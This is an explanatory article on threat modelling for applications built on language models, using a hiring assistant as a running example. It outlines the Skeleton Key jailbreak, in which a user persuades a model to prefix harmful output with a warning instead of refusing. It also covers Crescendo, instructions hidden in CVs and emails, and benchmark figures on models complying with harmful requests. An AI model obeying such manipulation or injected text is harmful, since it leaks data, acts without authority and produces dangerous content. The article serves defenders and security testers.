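# Threat modelling for applications built on generative AI: what a jailbreak such as Skeleton Key changes

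## What a threat model is, and where a language model fits in it

Threat modelling is a way of finding security problems in a system by studying its design. A team describes the system, works out how someone could misuse or break it, decides what to do about each problem, and checks whether it has done this well. The threat model is the written record of that work. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners and researchers recommend that teams start early and repeat the exercise often, and that anyone who cares about a system's safety take part.

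Most threat modelling methods are older than language models. Microsoft employees did much of the early work between about 1999 and 2012, for software whose behaviour programmers had spelled out line by line. A large language model, by contrast, is trained on a great deal of text and continues whatever text it receives. Developers now build these models into help desks and code editors. When someone publishes a new jailbreak, such as the Skeleton Key technique that Microsoft described in June 2024, those developers have to work out whether their threat model still holds.

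### The four questions

In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) organises threat modelling under four questions, whose wording developed between 2006 and 2014. For example, a company might apply them to a hiring assistant it builds for its recruiters. The assistant looks up applicants' CVs, scores them against a job description and can email invitations to interview.

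The first question is "What are we working on?" Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" leads a team to review the entire product, including finished parts that are hard to change. If the hiring assistant has run for a year and the team is now adding the email function, the answer is the email function.

The next question is "What can go wrong?" The wording is deliberately loose so that managers and engineers can contribute without first agreeing on what counts as a threat. Teams that want more structure can add a checklist such as STRIDE. An applicant might get an invitation they did not earn, or the assistant might credit someone with a degree they do not hold, and a recruiter might believe it. Nobody attacks anything in the second case, but Microsoft recommends including such accidents in the threat model too, in its guidance on threat modelling for AI systems.

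For each problem, the team asks "What are we going to do about it?" It can mitigate the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Eliminating a risk sometimes means giving up a feature. Shostack's example is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents. The company has to guard the pictures but never uses them again, so it is better off not collecting them.

The question "Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check on whether the team had drawn a diagram, found some threats and filed tickets for them. Shostack later widened it to include whether the people involved thought the effort worthwhile. The Manifesto's version is whether the team did a "good enough" job. Shostack, who helped write the Manifesto, has some doubts about that version because it is hard to say what good enough would be. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025), a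 proposal for partly automating threat models of applications that contain language models, reports that the field has no agreed benchmark for evaluating a threat model.

### Assets, attackers and diagrams

An asset is a valuable resource that the team wants to protect. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, an older guide, gives the data in a database as an example. For systems that include a language model, Microsoft's AI guidance adds users' trust in the answers, the integrity of the instructions the model receives, and the integrity of the system's resulting actions. The hiring company would list the CVs, the integrity of the shortlist, and its reputation, which its outgoing email can affect.

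An attacker is someone who wants to harm or misuse an asset. What attackers can access matters more here than what they want. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts them into seven kinds by their access, from a person who can only send messages and read the replies to an insider with access to logs and deployment settings. For most developers, the important ones are the ordinary user and the outsider who never uses the application but controls a web page, email or PDF that the application will later read.

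To see who can reach what, a team draws a data-flow diagram, a picture of the system's parts and the data that passes between them. Jedrzejewski and colleagues list four kinds of element. External entities are people or systems outside the team's control, processes are running code, data stores hold information, and data flows connect the rest. The team then marks trust boundaries across the flows, where data passes between parties or components that the team trusts to different degrees. In the hiring assistant's diagram, the recruiters, the applicants and the company that hosts the model are external entities, the application's server is a process, and the CV database and the saved conversations are data stores. A trust boundary runs between the applicants and the CV database because anyone can apply for a job. The diagram need not be formal. Shostack has seen teams start on a whiteboard,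 and accepts other kinds of diagram as long as they show what the team is working on.

### From a question to a prompt and back

Say a recruiter asks the assistant which of this week's applicants to interview. Between the question and the reply, the application does roughly this (the order of the parts varies):

1. It starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the application sends with every request. Here they might tell the model to score CVs against the job description and never to comment on an applicant's health. Descriptions of the available tools go in alongside. A tool is a function that the application lets the model call, such as the email function, and according to OpenAI's *Function calling* the descriptions reach the model as part of the system message.
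2. It adds the conversation so far. By default the model's host keeps no record between requests, so a developer who follows Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* sends the full history each time. The developer can even write the model's earlier replies by hand.
3. It searches for documents that bear on the question, in this case the week's CVs, and pastes in their text.
4. It adds the recruiter's new message.
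5. A template joins all of this into one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes as numbers. Special marker tokens show where each message begins and which role it belongs to. Underneath, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* puts it, the chat is "still just a sequence of tokens".
6. The model extends the sequence, token by token, until it produces a marker that ends its turn.
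7. The application reads the new text. If it is an answer, the application displays it. If it is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the arguments for it, the application's own code runs the tool, appends the result to the sequence and sends everything back for another round.

The roles are ranked. The format that OpenAI documents for its gpt-oss models has five, in descending order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. (The developer role holds what most people call the system prompt.) When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher role, so text in a tool result should never override the developer's instructions.

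An agent is a model that completes a task by choosing and making a series of tool calls, which can be long. To send an email with tools of this kind, the model only outputs a text request, and ordinary code, which the developer wrote and can restrict, sends the email.

### Where the trust boundaries run

Data crosses a trust boundary at several points on that path.

| Crossing | Who controls the text | What the hiring company should ask |
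| --- | --- | --- |
| The recruiter's message enters the application | An employee with a login | Which records may this person see? |
| A CV enters the prompt | A stranger | Could it contain instructions? |
| Saved history enters the prompt | Anyone who can write to the store | Could someone have altered earlier turns? |
| The prompt travels to the model's host | The company | May this data leave the building? |
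| The answer reaches the screen | Possibly anyone with text in the prompt | Who will rely on it? |
| A tool call reaches the application's code | Possibly anyone with text in the prompt | Would the company let that person make this call? |
| A tool's result enters the prompt | Whoever wrote the data that the tool fetched | Could it contain instructions? |

Once the CV is in the prompt, only the role markers and any labels the developer adds separate it from the system prompt, and these are not a security boundary. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for something else, and a carelessly written website passes it to the database to execute. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee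 that the database engine never interprets the typed text as a command. A language model has no equivalent safeguard, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. Training a model to respect the ranking of roles makes attacks harder, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the source of a text largely by how it sounds, even when the role marker contradicts that.

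So a reviewer cannot rely on a boundary between one part of the prompt and another. It is safer to assume that anyone with text in the prompt may have influenced the output, which is why the table lists strangers next to the answer and the tool call. Microsoft's AI guidance treats the code that assembles the prompt as a security boundary in its own right. That seems correct, because this code is the last place where the pieces of text are still separate and the source of each can be identified.

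The possible harm then depends on what the application does with the output. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database. A planted sentence may mislead one recruiter if it only reaches the recruiter's screen, but it can go out under the company's name if it reaches the email function.

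### Jailbreak or indirect prompt injection

A jailbreak is input with which a user gets a model to do something it was trained or instructed to refuse. For example, a recruiter might coax the hiring assistant into speculating about an applicant's health, which the system prompt forbids. The recruiter acts under their own login, with their own access, and sees the result. If the jailbreak also turns up records that the recruiter has no right to see, the company has made a separate mistake by giving the model wider access than the recruiter has.

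In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content, such as an email or web page, that the model reads on someone else's behalf. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. The applicant has no login and may never see the assistant's reply. The attack uses the access of the recruiter, who has only asked an ordinary question.

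Security writers disagree about what to call these attacks. In a June 2024 post, Microsoft called both kinds jailbreaks and divided them by who carries them out: an authorised user who wants more power over the system, or a third party whose data the system processes. Other authors distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection. Willison (2024), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", had complained three months before Microsoft's post that people were confusing the two. Willison defines them by their target. Prompt injection attacks an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the safety measures inside the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define them by their effect. A jailbreak gets a model to violate safety policies, and a prompt injection gets it to treat the attacker's content as instructions, so one attack can be both.

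These definitions can classify the same attack differently. If a recruiter types a message that overrides the company's scoring rules, the message is a jailbreak by Microsoft's definition and a prompt injection by Willison's. By Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's definitions, it is a prompt injection but probably not a jailbreak, because scoring rules are not really a safety policy.

For a threat model, Microsoft's distinction by attacker is the useful one because it determines which trust boundary the attack crosses and whose access it uses. Here, *jailbreak* means only an attack by the user, which Microsoft also calls direct prompt injection, and *indirect prompt injection* means an attack by a third party. *Prompt injection* on its own covers both, and is used where a source does not separate them.

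### When the same input gives different outputs

Testers of ordinary software can usually assume that a safeguard that worked once will work again on the same input. Microsoft warned developers in a June 2024 post that this assumption does not hold for language models. A model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, so the model can refuse a prompt once and comply with the same prompt later.

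One blocked attack is therefore weak evidence. Testers instead report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed in a given test. Even an attack with a low rate can be likely to succeed if someone repeats it enough. If an attack works 1 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, someone who tries it 100 times has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, of succeeding at least once.

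Scale has a similar effect without any attacker. In its AI guidance, Microsoft notes that behaviour seen once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide, and it tells teams to set priorities by severity alone, not severity multiplied by likelihood. That advice suits Microsoft better than it suits a small firm. In a hiring assistant that answers 500 questions a day, a one-in-a-million accident would happen about once every five and a half years. But the average doesn't limit an attacker, who can repeat a prompt until it works, so the advice holds for deliberate attacks on a firm of any size.

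Ordinary software can also reject input that does not fit a fixed format. A CV has no such format. As David C notes, an attacker can rephrase the same instruction in endless ways, so a team cannot list the dangerous inputs in advance.

This changes what a team can promise when it responds to a threat. Microsoft says traditional threat modelling assumes that teams can mitigate risks completely, whereas threat modelling for AI aims to limit the blast radius, meaning everything that can be harmed if one part of the system fails or an attacker takes it over. This is a little unfair to the older practice, since Shostack's four responses include accepting a risk. But a team using a language model can be certain from the start that some residual risk will remain after all its chosen measures are in place. David C concludes that if the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system's security, the system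 may not be a good use for a language model. The hiring company could, for instance, let the assistant score CVs but leave the invitations to its recruiters.

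## Skeleton Key: what Microsoft reported in 2024 and what it advised developers

Microsoft described Skeleton Key on 26 June 2024 in *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, had discovered it while helping the company's AI red team, which tests AI products by attacking them. He had already mentioned the attack at Microsoft's Build conference, calling it Master Key.

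Russinovich discovered Skeleton Key by accident. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Mark Russinovich Talks Jailbreaks* (2024), he recalls trying out Llama 3, a model from Meta that anyone can download, one Sunday evening and asking it about its standing instructions. A few messages later, the model was answering questions it should have refused. He thought this was a gap in Meta's safety training until the same approach worked on models from Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic.

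### The technique and the test

Skeleton Key takes several turns. The user asks the model to add to its safety rules rather than drop them, so that it puts a warning before forbidden content instead of refusing to produce it. Some models complied only after the user made reassuring claims about the purpose of the conversation. Once a model complies, the user can ask for harmful material directly.

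This last point sets the attack apart from Crescendo, a jailbreak that Microsoft published in April 2024. In Crescendo, the user approaches a forbidden topic in small steps, and Microsoft had trouble filtering it because no single message looked like a threat. In Skeleton Key, the user eventually makes the harmful request in plain words, so a filter has a chance of detecting it.

Microsoft tested the attack in April and May 2024 on seven models: Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct, Google's Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and Cohere's Command R Plus. The requests covered explosives, bioweapons, political content, self-harm, racism, drugs, graphic sex and violence. All seven models complied fully, with the warning at the start of their responses.

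Microsoft's test showed that the attack could work on all seven models, but Microsoft did not publish how many requests it made or how often each model complied. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the test is also a poor guide to how well current models' refusals hold up. Before publishing, Microsoft told the affected companies what it had found. It also updated its Copilot assistants and used Prompt Shields, a filter it offers to Azure customers, to detect and block the attack.

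### GPT-4 and the system message

Skeleton Key did not work on GPT-4 when the request came in an ordinary user message, but it did when the request was in the system message, the field that holds the system prompt. Microsoft took this as a sign that GPT-4's separation of system and user messages was working. But GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, was among the seven models that failed, so a developer could not count on keeping this protection after switching models.

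How companies train chat models helps explain the exception. According to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), training never includes a system prompt that tells the model to do something bad, and the training examples show the model following its system prompts. Training does include harmful requests in user messages. An attacker who can write the system prompt can therefore put harmful instructions in a field that the model has learned to obey.

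Microsoft noted that most software built on GPT-4 doesn't let users write to the system prompt. Some does, and a developer can allow it without noticing. For example, if the hiring assistant has a settings page where recruiters describe how it should behave, and the application pastes their text into the system prompt, any recruiter can put a jailbreak there, where GPT-4 failed to resist it. A recruiter can do the same with a job title if the code copies it into the system prompt from a profile that the recruiter can edit.

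OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers to pass untrusted text in user messages rather than in developer messages, its term for this part of the prompt. A menu on the settings page would be better still. The recruiter would pick "formal" or "friendly", and the application would insert wording that the developer wrote.

Text in this field can matter even when its writer means no harm. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept each attack fixed and changed only the system prompt, adding personality descriptions unrelated to safety. One attack on Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, succeeded 2 per cent of the time without a personality and 58 per cent of the time with a conscientious one. For a different model and attack, the rate fell from 54 per cent to as little as 2. No personality was safe in every combination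 of model and attack. Without a jailbreak, the models refused every harmful request, whatever the personality. All seven models were small, open and fairly old, so the numbers may not apply to a current product, but they are still a good reason to test an application with the settings its users will choose.

Model companies have worked on the separation since 2024. OpenAI explained its current scheme in March 2026. Every policy and instruction has an authority level, and the model should put hard safety boundaries ahead of a user's request. Under this scheme, a user who gets into the system field would gain the developer's authority but not OpenAI's. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions with different authority levels and raised its average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent.

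Developers' own rules are still fairly easy to break. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on conflicts such as a user asking for a word that the system prompt forbids. The models followed the system prompt 84.6 per cent of the time on average. They did worst on rules about which tools they could call, which are probably the rules developers most want to rely on.

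Users should also not be able to rewrite the saved conversation, which is part of the prompt. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, from March 2025, reports that systems are not susceptible to a jailbreak that alters the conversation history if they keep that history on their own servers.

### What a model can do and what it is willing to do

The part of the Skeleton Key post that matters most for a threat model is a short argument about what a jailbreak can lead to. Microsoft describes the impact of any jailbreak as narrowing the gap between what a model is capable of doing and what it is willing to do. ("Willing" is shorthand for what the model's training and instructions let through.) Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

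Premise 1: The attacker is someone who already has legitimate access to the model.

What the model can do depends on what it learned in training and on the access the application gives it, including the credentials its tools use.

Premise 3: What the model is willing to do is less than this, because its training and the system prompt hold it back.

Premise 4: A jailbreak increases what the model is willing to do and adds nothing to what it can do.

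A jailbreak does not by itself let an attacker access another user's data, take control of the system or send data out of it.

Two months earlier, Microsoft had similarly said that Crescendo defeated content filtering but did not directly threaten other users' privacy or the system's security.

The premises seem right to me as a description of a jailbreak, but the conclusion does not follow from them.

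The argument also depends on the model being unable to reach anything its user could not reach anyway. Microsoft comes close to stating this when it describes the model's capability, in brackets, as "given the user credentials". The argument fails if the application runs on other credentials.

On 4 June, three weeks before the Skeleton Key post, Microsoft published a list of risks that could follow from a jailbreak, with unauthorised data access and exfiltration of sensitive data at the top. The two posts conflict partly in wording, because the earlier one also uses "jailbreak" for indirect prompt injection. But the earlier post also describes authorised users extending their own powers, which the later post seems to rule out.

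The two posts agree only if an application enforces permissions outside the model and gives the model no more access than the person using it has. A user's jailbreak then cannot give that user unauthorised access to data, because the model can reach only data the user is already allowed to access. If either condition fails, the risks on the earlier list apply again.

### An assistant on a shared account

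Suppose the hiring company has offices in Leeds and Bristol, and recruiters may see only their own office's applicants. The assistant reads the CV database through a shared service account, which belongs to the application and can read every record. The system prompt contains the current recruiter's office and an instruction to search only that office's records.

A Leeds recruiter jailbreaks the assistant and asks for the Bristol applicants' salary expectations. The model calls the search tool, which sends the database a valid request from the service account, and the database returns the records. The model already had access to the Bristol records, and only an instruction had kept it from retrieving them for the recruiter. The jailbreak made the model disregard that instruction, which is all Microsoft says a jailbreak does.

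The company could fix this by having its code attach the recruiter's own identity to every search and having the database refuse anything that the recruiter may not see. The same jailbreak would then return nothing from Bristol. There are two easy mistakes to make here:

- The code may take the recruiter's identity from the model's output. If the search tool has a field for the recruiter's name and the model fills it in, a jailbroken model can fill in someone else's. The identity has to come from the login.
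- The application may paste restricted records into the prompt and tell the model not to mention them. Anything in the prompt is already within the model's reach, so the permission check has to come before the prompt is assembled.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security advice, recommends the same approach in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. It advises that the systems that carry out requests should check each one against the security policy, and that developers should not rely on a model to decide whether an action is allowed.

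Shared access also causes trouble without a jailbreak. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, the person who makes an agent can connect one of its tools to another service with their own credentials. Everyone who uses the agent then reaches that service using the maker's credentials, so an ordinary question could bring up something the user should not see. Microsoft warns that this can expose too much data or too many capabilities, and lets administrators control the practice.

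### Where the argument stops

Some applications cannot meet the condition about access, because their purpose is to do things that users are not allowed to do themselves. A bank's customer cannot approve their own loan, but a model that handles applications might be able to, so the bank could lose money even if no other customer's data leaked. The 4 June post also covers this case, giving loan and hiring systems as examples where an attacker could come to control decisions.

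On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Russinovich compares a language model to a very junior employee who is sharp and eager but easily persuaded. A company would not let such a person approve a million-dollar purchase. In these applications, ordinary code has to limit what the model may approve. To estimate the damage without that limit, David C suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to the model's tools and asking what the worst result would be.

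The argument also does not cover indirect prompt injection. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that summarises a malicious email and, following instructions in it, searches the user's mailbox for sensitive messages and sends their contents to the attacker. The data leaks even though the assistant uses only the user's own credentials and so has no more access than the user. Matching the model's access to the user's therefore protects users from one another but not from an outsider whose text the model reads.

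### The four layers

For developers who want to protect their own applications, Microsoft recommends four layers of defence.

1. An input filter checks messages on their way to the model and blocks those that look harmful or malicious. For an attack that takes several turns, it helps if the filter can see the whole conversation. Microsoft found that giving its existing filters the earlier turns, without improving the filters themselves, made Crescendo significantly less effective.
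2. The system message tells the model how to behave and instructs it to resist attempts to undermine its safety rules. This is cheap to add, but it is also the layer that Skeleton Key attacks most directly, since the attack consists of persuading the model to revise its rules.
3. An output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. It can catch harmful text however the user obtained it, including by a jailbreak that nobody has published yet.
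4. Abuse monitoring looks for repeated content or behaviour that suggests someone is misusing the service. An account that sends thirty versions of the same refused request would stand out, even if each message looked harmless.

Microsoft suggests using a separate AI system for monitoring, reasoning that malicious instructions will not influence it. This is too optimistic as a general rule. A monitoring model also has to read the attacker's text, so separation only means that the attacker has to fool two models.

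Microsoft also recommends setting its filters to the most restrictive threshold. The 4 June post more carefully recommends the most restrictive setting that suits the application. The difference would matter to a recruiter hiring demolition engineers, because the strictest setting could block CVs that mention explosives for legitimate reasons.

All four layers deal with text. They can make a jailbreak less likely to succeed or help detect it sooner, but none of them changes which records the Leeds recruiter's assistant can read. A developer could install all four and still keep the shared account. Microsoft gives better advice on this point in the 4 June post, which is to assume that any model could be susceptible to a jailbreak and to limit the damage. The post's diagram of a layered defence includes identity management and data access controls.

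By February 2026 these controls had become central to Microsoft's advice. Its *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends least privilege (giving each part of a system only the access it needs), lists of permitted external calls, and human approval for actions that are risky or hard to undo. These measures are designed for a model that may misunderstand what someone intends, so they don't depend on the model refusing anything.

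### Updating the threat model and the tests

The Skeleton Key post advises anyone who builds a model, or an application that uses one, to consider how this type of attack could affect their threat model. It gives no procedure, but its argument about capability suggests where to look. A team can mark each threat it has listed for which the written response is that the model will refuse. For the hiring assistant, these might include a recruiter asking about an applicant's health and a recruiter asking for another office's applicants.

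Skeleton Key weakens the response in both places, but the remedies differ. The company can move the rule about offices into the database, where no conversation can affect it. A rule about speculating on someone's health is harder to move, because the model can produce the speculation from a CV that the recruiter is entitled to read. Filters and monitoring can reduce that risk, and the company has to decide whether it can accept the remaining risk.

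Microsoft also advises developers to include the attack in their red teaming, and has added it to PyRIT, its free testing tool. The tests should run against the finished application, with its real system prompt and tools. Testers also need to check more than the wording of the replies. After a successful jailbreak, a tester logged in as a Leeds recruiter may get a polite answer that includes Bristol's applicants, and a test that looks only for harmful language would record a pass.

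## How far refusals and filters can be relied on: tests from 2025 and 2026

Once a team has marked every threat whose written response is "the model will refuse", it needs to know how often the model will refuse. The seven models that failed Microsoft's Skeleton Key test in 2024 are out of date, but researchers have tested many newer ones. Attack success rates published in 2026 range from under 1 per cent to more than 90 per cent, depending on the model, the attack and what the testers counted as a success.

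### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which ranks four companies' flagship models. The researchers asked the models for help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and with cyberattacks. AI companies have worked hardest on safeguards in these areas, so a model that fails here probably fails elsewhere too.

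The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which an attacker can reuse across requests. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one of the five domains.

To find some, they broke known jailbreaks down into 67 components and recombined them. Software put together 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. Running all 1,500 on the full set of 360 requests against four models would have taken over two million attempts, so they tested in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

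1. Each combination faced 8 requests and had to succeed on at least 4.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests and had to succeed on at least half.
3. Whatever was left faced all 72 requests in the domain and had to reach the 75 per cent mark.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one, by domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
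| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $102 to $206, but over $14,200 in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $307 to $581, but over $14,200 in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in every domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in every domain |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok 4.5. None were universal against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

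The costs need some explanation. Timm and colleagues also give lower headline figures of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are averages: the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, but has to make sure that it works. The table's figures assume an attacker who tries each combination on 8 requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and runs the survivors on 103 requests in all. If a share *s* of the combinations survives, each combination takes 8 + 95*s* attempts on average. Suppose a tenth survive and one combination in 50 turns out to be universal. The attacker then needs about 50 × 17.5 = 875 attempts, which would cost $175 at 20 cents each. (The full estimate also corrects for jailbreaks that are near-copies of one another.)

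These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the attacker skips the quick check, the typical cost for Grok 4.5 rises from $164 to $925. The prices also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's toolkit. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the prices because it stayed the same under every setting the testers tried.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result when it says $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. In the full results, a jailbreak counted if it worked in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology.

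### What a score of zero means

A test of 1,000 random combinations found no universal jailbreak, but some could still exist. By a standard statistical rule, zero in 1,000 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. The toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations, so hundreds of thousands of them could be universal jailbreaks.

The testers also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, because these cost too much to run at this scale. The omission may matter a good deal. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but the UK's AI Security Institute found one within hours, according to CybersecAsia.

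The automated scoring missed 24 per cent of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers confirmed, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Measurement error is less of a worry for the zero counts for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, because people checked 200 responses from these models and found no successful jailbreaks that the scoring had missed.

For most developers, the subject matter is a bigger limitation. Timm and colleagues point out that someone who wants instructions for a weapon can choose the weakest model on the market. That person has no reason to pick a hiring assistant. But a recruiter who wants to see another office's applicants has to jailbreak their own company's assistant. The recruiter's company wrote the rule against this, and an AI company's weapons filters don't enforce it.

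### Single requests and longer conversations

A model can resist universal jailbreaks, which can be reused across requests, and still give harmful replies to individual requests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, from fraud and harassment to bad medical advice. A reply counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful. Claude Fable 5, for which no universal jailbreak had been found, produced 620 such replies.

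Franco ran two kinds of attack in full against all three models. Their combined success rate was 5.76 per cent against Opus 4.8, 2.72 per cent against Fable 5 and 8.19 per cent against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. A developer who upgraded from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 might therefore have tripled the success rate of these attacks. The comparison is not exact, because Franco used a different model to generate the attacks on Fable 5.1. Still, the gap was especially wide for a single persuasive rewording with no second try, which worked 0.42 per cent of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63 per cent on Fable 5.1.

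Attacks usually succeed more often when the attacker can keep talking. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports Cisco's tests of 15 closed models, which customers can use only through a company's service. Cisco used about 30,000 single messages and nearly 7,000 attacks spread over several turns. The success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18 per cent for single messages to 73 per cent for multi-turn attacks, and the rate against GPT-5.4 rose from low single digits to nearly 25 per cent. Anthropic's models also started in the low single digits and ended between 11 and 16 per cent. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted multi-turn attacks better than single messages, and its multi-turn rate of 8 per cent was the lowest of the models tested.

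Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest rate, 88 per cent, with its reasoning mode off, which is the default. Turning reasoning on roughly halved the rate. A developer might easily leave it off to save time and money without thinking of this as a security decision.

All these percentages depend on how the replies are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one kind of attack on three models in two ways. Keyword matching gave a success rate of 96.0 per cent, and a judge model with a stricter scoring guide gave 2.7 per cent. Franco's five judges all looked at the same 6,840 attempts, and one called 66.5 per cent of them harmful while another called only 20.0 per cent harmful. Rates from different tests are therefore not comparable, and a developer choosing between two models needs a test that includes both.

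### Open-weight models

Many companies build on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that sells access to its own model usually puts filters around it, but a developer who downloads a model gets only the refusals trained into it and has to add any filters separately. Attackers can also download the same model and practise on it privately, without any abuse monitoring.

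Safety training itself varies a great deal between models. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside known single-message jailbreaks. The overall share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent. For the three smaller models, the average rise was about 21 percentage points. Three of the larger ones, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies with the jailbreaks than without them.

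Maple and colleagues are cautious about that last result. A model may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, it may have failed to understand the disguised request, or the automated judge may have made mistakes. There is also direct evidence against relying on the result. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write harmful requests for their leaderboard. A model can do well on average against eleven attacks and still be open to a twelfth, which is all an attacker needs.

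Open-weight models aren't always the weaker choice. In *aiXamine* (2026), four Qwen3.5 models scored between 98 and 99 out of 100 for jailbreak robustness, about level with Claude 4.5 and well above GPT-5 at 90 and Gemini 3 at 70. One of the four has only 9 billion parameters, which suggests that small models aren't always fragile. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* describes an older US government comparison in which DeepSeek's models complied with harmful requests in 95 to 100 per cent of tests that used public jailbreaks, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for the American models. The American group included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is open-weight.

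Refusals are harder to rely on when models run as agents. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports tests of four open-weight models, running as agents, on 194 malicious requests that came directly from the user. GLM-5.2 fully refused 71.6 per cent, Kimi K3 69.6 per cent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.8 per cent and K2-Horizon 58.2 per cent. Some of the other requests failed harmlessly, but roughly a quarter to a third of all requests ended in help the user could act on. Government testers have found similar gaps in cybersecurity. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, reported in July 2026 that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits, and TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

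The most recent figures are for indirect prompt injection, where the attacker is a third party. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker of such tests in December. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers with up to 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. A low score here doesn't show that a model resists its own users, so it doesn't belong in the jailbreak row of a threat model.

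### What a jailbroken model can still do

Microsoft argued that a jailbreak such as Skeleton Key gives a model no new abilities. Developers might hope that a jailbreak also makes the model's answers worse, because the model has to work through a convoluted prompt that could impair them. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax.

Strong models now lose little of their ability when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested five Claude models at Anthropic in May 2026, using 28 jailbreaks and five sets of multiple-choice science questions. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a patient attacker would. They measured the loss as a share of the model's normal score, so a model that drops from 80 correct answers to 74 has lost 7.5 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model,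 lost 33.1 per cent on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its thinking set to the maximum, lost 7.7 per cent.

The jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8 per cent on the test that demanded the most reasoning and 12.0 per cent on the one that demanded the least. In an early experiment with an agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals lost 40 per cent of its performance under a handful of the jailbreaks, so jailbroken models may still fail more often on long agent tasks.

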